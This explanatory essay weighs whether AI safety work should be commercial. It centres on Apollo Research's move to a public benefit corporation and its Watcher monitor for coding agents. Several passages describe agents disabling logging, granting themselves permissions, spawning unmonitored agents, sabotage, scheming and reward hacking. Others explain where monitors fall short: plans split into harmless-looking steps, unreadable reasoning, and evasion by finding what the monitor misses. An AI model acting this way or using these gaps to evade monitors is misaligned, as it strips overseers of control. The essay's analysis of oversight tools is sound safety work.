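A customer can count leaked files and deleted databases, so a vendor can earn money by preventing them. Few customers will pay to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people and that nobody can measure in advance. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks vendors can still work on preventing such catastrophes, because some tools that stop everyday failures would also help against severe ones.

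### Hobbhahn's argument

In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Hobbhahn uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that could automate safety research, for example by running a project that would take a human expert six months. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and also makes a profit. The argument has four premises:

1. AGI will be a scaled-up version of present systems, so many of today's safety tools will still work on it.
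2. Some methods that solve common problems, such as leaks of company data, also work on severe ones, such as an AI agent secretly working against its developer.
3. AI will do more and more of the safety research itself. This will take a lot of computing, and investors can usually pay for it faster than donors can.
4. Companies that care only about profit will build the right products too late, because someone has to prepare for these risks before they cause any losses.

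Hobbhahn says almost everything depends on how much carries over from the product to future systems. If little does, turning research into a product is a distraction, and commercial incentives may pull an organization away from more useful work. People who think safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject the argument for such products.

Product work can help less per dollar than direct work on severe risks and still help more in total, if a company can raise enough extra money. Suppose an organization could get $3 million a year from donors for direct work, or have $20 million a year to spend on a product as a company. If each dollar of product work helps as much as 25 cents of direct work, the company does the equivalent of $5 million of direct work. At 10 cents, it does the equivalent of only $2 million, less than it would have done with donor funding.

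### Models are becoming harder to monitor

The premise that AGI will resemble present systems looks stronger than it did when Hobbhahn made the argument in January, because current models are already doing some of the work that AGI would automate. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by September, up from under 1% in February.

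But a future model can have the same basic design and still be harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute tracks the properties that make this possible when it tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

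Researchers at OpenAI expect the same trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Better pretraining and some design changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the changes that affect them are ordinary ways to improve a model, so a monitor could become outdated without any change of paradigm.

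Hobbhahn had allowed for some of this. Even if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, an agent still has to act through code and other interfaces, which people will probably be able to inspect for longer. A monitor that reads actions should therefore stay useful longer than one that relies on reasoning. But it has less evidence of intent, since a deleted file could be a mistake or sabotage, and a capable agent might spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless. Monitors will probably remain useful against clumsy agents for longer than against devious ones.

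### Which products carry over?

Hobbhahn describes two ways for a commercial product to help against severe risks. A vendor may develop a general method, such as a well-calibrated monitor, and adapt it to new kinds of failure. Or the solution to a common problem may apply directly, as when access controls that keep out human intruders also restrict a misaligned AI. By that standard, the main products might rank roughly like this, from least to most promising:

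| Product | Why customers buy it now | Likely help against severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leak filters | To keep private information inside the company | Little, because they mostly look for known patterns and a capable agent could disguise the data |
| Evaluation software | To check that an AI application works and resists attacks | Some, because it can run new tests, though old results are a poor guide to new models |
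| Monitors for coding agents | To prevent deletions, leaks and outages | Moderate, because some of the dangerous actions are the same, but the agent may try to hide them |
| Access controls | To limit what staff, intruders and agents can reach | Fairly high, until an agent can break the controls or persuade someone to lift them |
| Interpretability tools | To find out why a model misbehaves | Possibly the highest, because they might reveal hidden goals, but also the least proven |

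Hobbhahn would probably rate monitoring higher. Hobbhahn considers it the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product because many kinds of customers should want it and much of what vendors learn should carry over, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

Interpretability might help most against severe risks, but the main customers who buy it for safety work are the few frontier developers. Filters that prevent data leaks have more potential customers, since any company with private data might buy one.

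### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money for other projects. On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its reasons included growing demand for its research and evaluations, and the need for much more safety work than a nonprofit could easily support.

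The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said the investors offered more than it was seeking, but didn't say how much. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and research.

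Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of rapid and dangerous AI progress. The board had three seats at the time, so mission directors would hold a third of the votes, and the same share if it expanded to six. They could argue against a profitable change of direction but couldn't block it alone in an ordinary majority vote.

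The legal form may not constrain Apollo much either. In Delaware, which has the best-known law on public benefit corporations, usually only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to make directors respect the public purpose. In the online discussion of Hobbhahn's argument, someone from another safety startup, Fulcrum Research, said that no investor had seemed to care that Fulcrum was a public benefit corporation. That suggests the form does a young company little harm, but also that investors don't expect it to change much.

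Apollo Research's own rules may matter more. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo asks for a fair market price for its evaluations, refuses pay that depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Selling a monitor to one of these companies would create a different conflict of interest. That could easily happen, because Apollo said it would first offer its product to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents.

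### How Watcher works

The product is Watcher, the monitor for coding agents that Apollo introduced with the networking company Tailscale in February 2026 (Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). At first it looked for more than 20 kinds of failure. By the time customers could sign up without talking to a salesperson, Apollo had drawn on research into more than 40 kinds of failure and tens of thousands of coding sessions (Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*).

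Apollo Research now reports that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) a month for startups that build agents and for multinational companies. That is real use, but it is hard to estimate revenue from it. If each programmer's agents processed a billion tokens a month, 2,000 programmers would account for two trillion, and some of them might pay nothing because Watcher has a free version.

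Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how the real-time version decides what to block. Fixed rules approve or deny about 55% of actions. A cheap AI model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. In everyday use, the system blocks fewer than one action in 1,000.

Watcher rates each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the customer's organization) according to how much control the user would lose by allowing it. An action may do direct damage, as when an agent exposes a database, or it may show that the agent no longer follows its user's intentions, as when it takes a major shortcut ten minutes into a several-hour task. Apollo expects this loss of control over the agent to become the main problem as agents work longer without supervision.

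This is good evidence that what customers buy today helps somewhat against severe risks. Watcher looks for agents that switch off logging, give themselves extra permissions or start other agents outside the monitor's view. An agent would probably need to do several of these things to start a rogue deployment like those METR considered plausible. But the highest level on the scale is a catastrophe for the customer, not for society.

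The test results are less informative about severe risks, because Apollo's researchers inserted the failures themselves, whereas an agent trying to get past Watcher could look for the kinds of action it misses. Apollo put the failures into recordings of real coding sessions, producing a set of 1,965 actions. Watcher caught 93% of the failures rated 8 to 10, including all those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none of the harmless actions. It added 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agents.

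By default, Watcher uses an OpenAI model for screening and an Anthropic model for the final decision, but customers can choose others. Watcher can therefore improve whenever better models become available, which supports Hobbhahn's view that monitoring will carry over. But with the defaults, someone using Anthropic's Claude Code has one Claude model judging another, and the two may share blind spots.

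### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn worries most that safety companies will get "pulled sideways" into more profitable work. A company that sells safety evaluations might find that AI developers pay more for capability tests. A maker of safety monitors might start selling them as tools for analyzing what models can do. A vendor with too few customers among AI developers might turn to ordinary business software.

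The temptation is strongest with training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for the model and a grader that scores its attempts. Evaluations have much the same parts, so a company that builds one can easily build the other. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research group Epoch AI. One, an employee of an environment company, estimated that the company received 10 to 20 times as many requests for environments to train models as for environments to benchmark them.

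Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year, but counts only vendors that focus on coding and computer use. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026, but those budgets cover much more than environments.

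Sales figures from a single vendor are easier to interpret. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) recounts a report by The Information that Mercor, which sells training data and model evaluations, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of this revenue came from companies that develop AI models, which works out to about $559 million.

Developers don't publish comparable figures for outside safety work. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord hired one of the embedded teams assumed earlier, at $3 million a year, together they would spend $9 million in half a year, about a sixtieth of what Mercor received. This comparison makes the data business look a little bigger than it is, because Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

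Clear cases of safety vendors drifting this way are harder to find. Patronus AI, founded in 2023 to catch errors and unsafe output from language models, later began selling training environments, but it had never focused on catastrophic risks. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit, to found Mechanize, which also builds training environments.

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites OpenAI as the standard warning. OpenAI began as a nonprofit committed to safety, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. A commenter replied that Anthropic had kept safeguards the US Secretary of War wanted removed, even with a $200 million contract at stake. Both companies build frontier models, so the pressures on them differ from those on a company that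 sells monitors.

Apollo doesn't seem to have moved into training environments. If anything, its research has moved further from what customers need today. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes the study of how scheming might arise in future models Apollo's top research priority, ahead of evaluations, on the grounds that evaluations can't show what the next generation of models will do. That is reassuring about Apollo's motives, but it suggests that lessons from current models carry over less reliably than Hobbhahn's argument requires.

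Drift can undo the benefit of becoming a company even if the company grows. If the $20 million company in the earlier example moved 60% of its budget into environments that did nothing for safety, it would do the equivalent of $2 million of direct work instead of $5 million. That $2 million is less than it could have done with donations.

Some environment work does help. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality, because a model that can fool its grader learns to cheat. Developers pay for better graders to get more capable models, but the models may also learn fewer bad habits. A safety vendor could reasonably sell such graders. Selling its safety tests the same way would be risky, because a developer might train on them, and vendors don't always know how customers use their environments.

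### Is private capital necessary?

Hobbhahn guessed that an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, but in January the work still required too much human labor for more computing to help much. Donors can provide that much money, since METR raised $71 million in six months. METR, a nonprofit, also gained access to the most capable internal models at four developers, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

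METR is exceptionally well known, but smaller nonprofits may depend on one or two donors. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. A company can also run out of investors, but there are many more investors than donors to ask. Access to capital is therefore a good reason for some safety groups, but not all, to become companies.

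The premise that the market needs a push now looks weaker. In January, Hobbhahn thought a market for AGI safety products would take years to appear by default. A market for ordinary agent monitoring appeared in months, judging by the $372 million that investors put into eight companies and the monitors that developers now bundle with their coding agents. Companies like Apollo can still add protection against failures that customers haven't experienced yet, but their good intentions would make little difference if they sold only what other vendors sell.

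One reader who was thinking of building safety monitors raised a different problem. Better monitors make AI more useful to businesses, so developers earn more and can build more powerful models sooner. Apollo replied that its monitors were unlikely to speed up frontier development, since developers already have hundreds of people working on that full-time. This seems right for one small vendor, but less so for a whole industry whose investors hope to speed up AI adoption.

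### Donations or revenue?

People who favor companies often say that having to earn revenue keeps safety work useful. Dave Orr, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, argues that nonprofits can easily spend years on projects that sound good to funders but change nothing, while a business quickly learns whether customers want its product. Kat Woods, who has founded several charities, replies that "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter" and that customers usually care more about their own lives than about improving the world.

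Both are partly right, because customers notice frequent problems much sooner than rare ones. If a monitor wrongly blocks 50 of the 10,000 actions that a company's agents take each day, the company's programmers will complain within hours. They might never find out that the monitor would miss an agent that copied itself to another server. Vendors therefore have a much stronger financial incentive to make monitors cheap and unobtrusive than to make them catch rare sabotage.

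Geoff Ralston, whose fund SAIF invested in Apollo, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety must become profitable to reach the scale it needs. But he thinks purely commercial solutions are unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned AI. He says those dangers require public money, international cooperation and long-term research. Hobbhahn similarly thinks that theoretical research and most work on AI governance belong in nonprofits or governments.

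Another reader of Hobbhahn's argument suggested that founders should first sell whatever customers want and build the safety product later, once they have money and staff. Many successful startups have changed direction. But Hobbhahn warns about this kind of reasoning, since almost any profitable detour can look like preparation for safety work. By the time the company can afford to build the safety product, its investors and employees may have joined for the other one.

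Hobbhahn would let researchers explore a product for about six months before they chose a legal form. The funding would then become an investment if they founded a company and a donation if they founded a nonprofit. The researchers could use the six months to test whether what they learn from customers helps against severe risks. For example, they could build one monitor using failures reported by customers and another without them, then instruct agents to commit kinds of sabotage that no customer had reported. If the monitor built with customer data caught 70% of the sabotage and the other caught 50%, that would be a good argument for founding a company. If the two did equally well, the researchers would have learned little from their customers about severe risks, and donors would probably be the better source of money.
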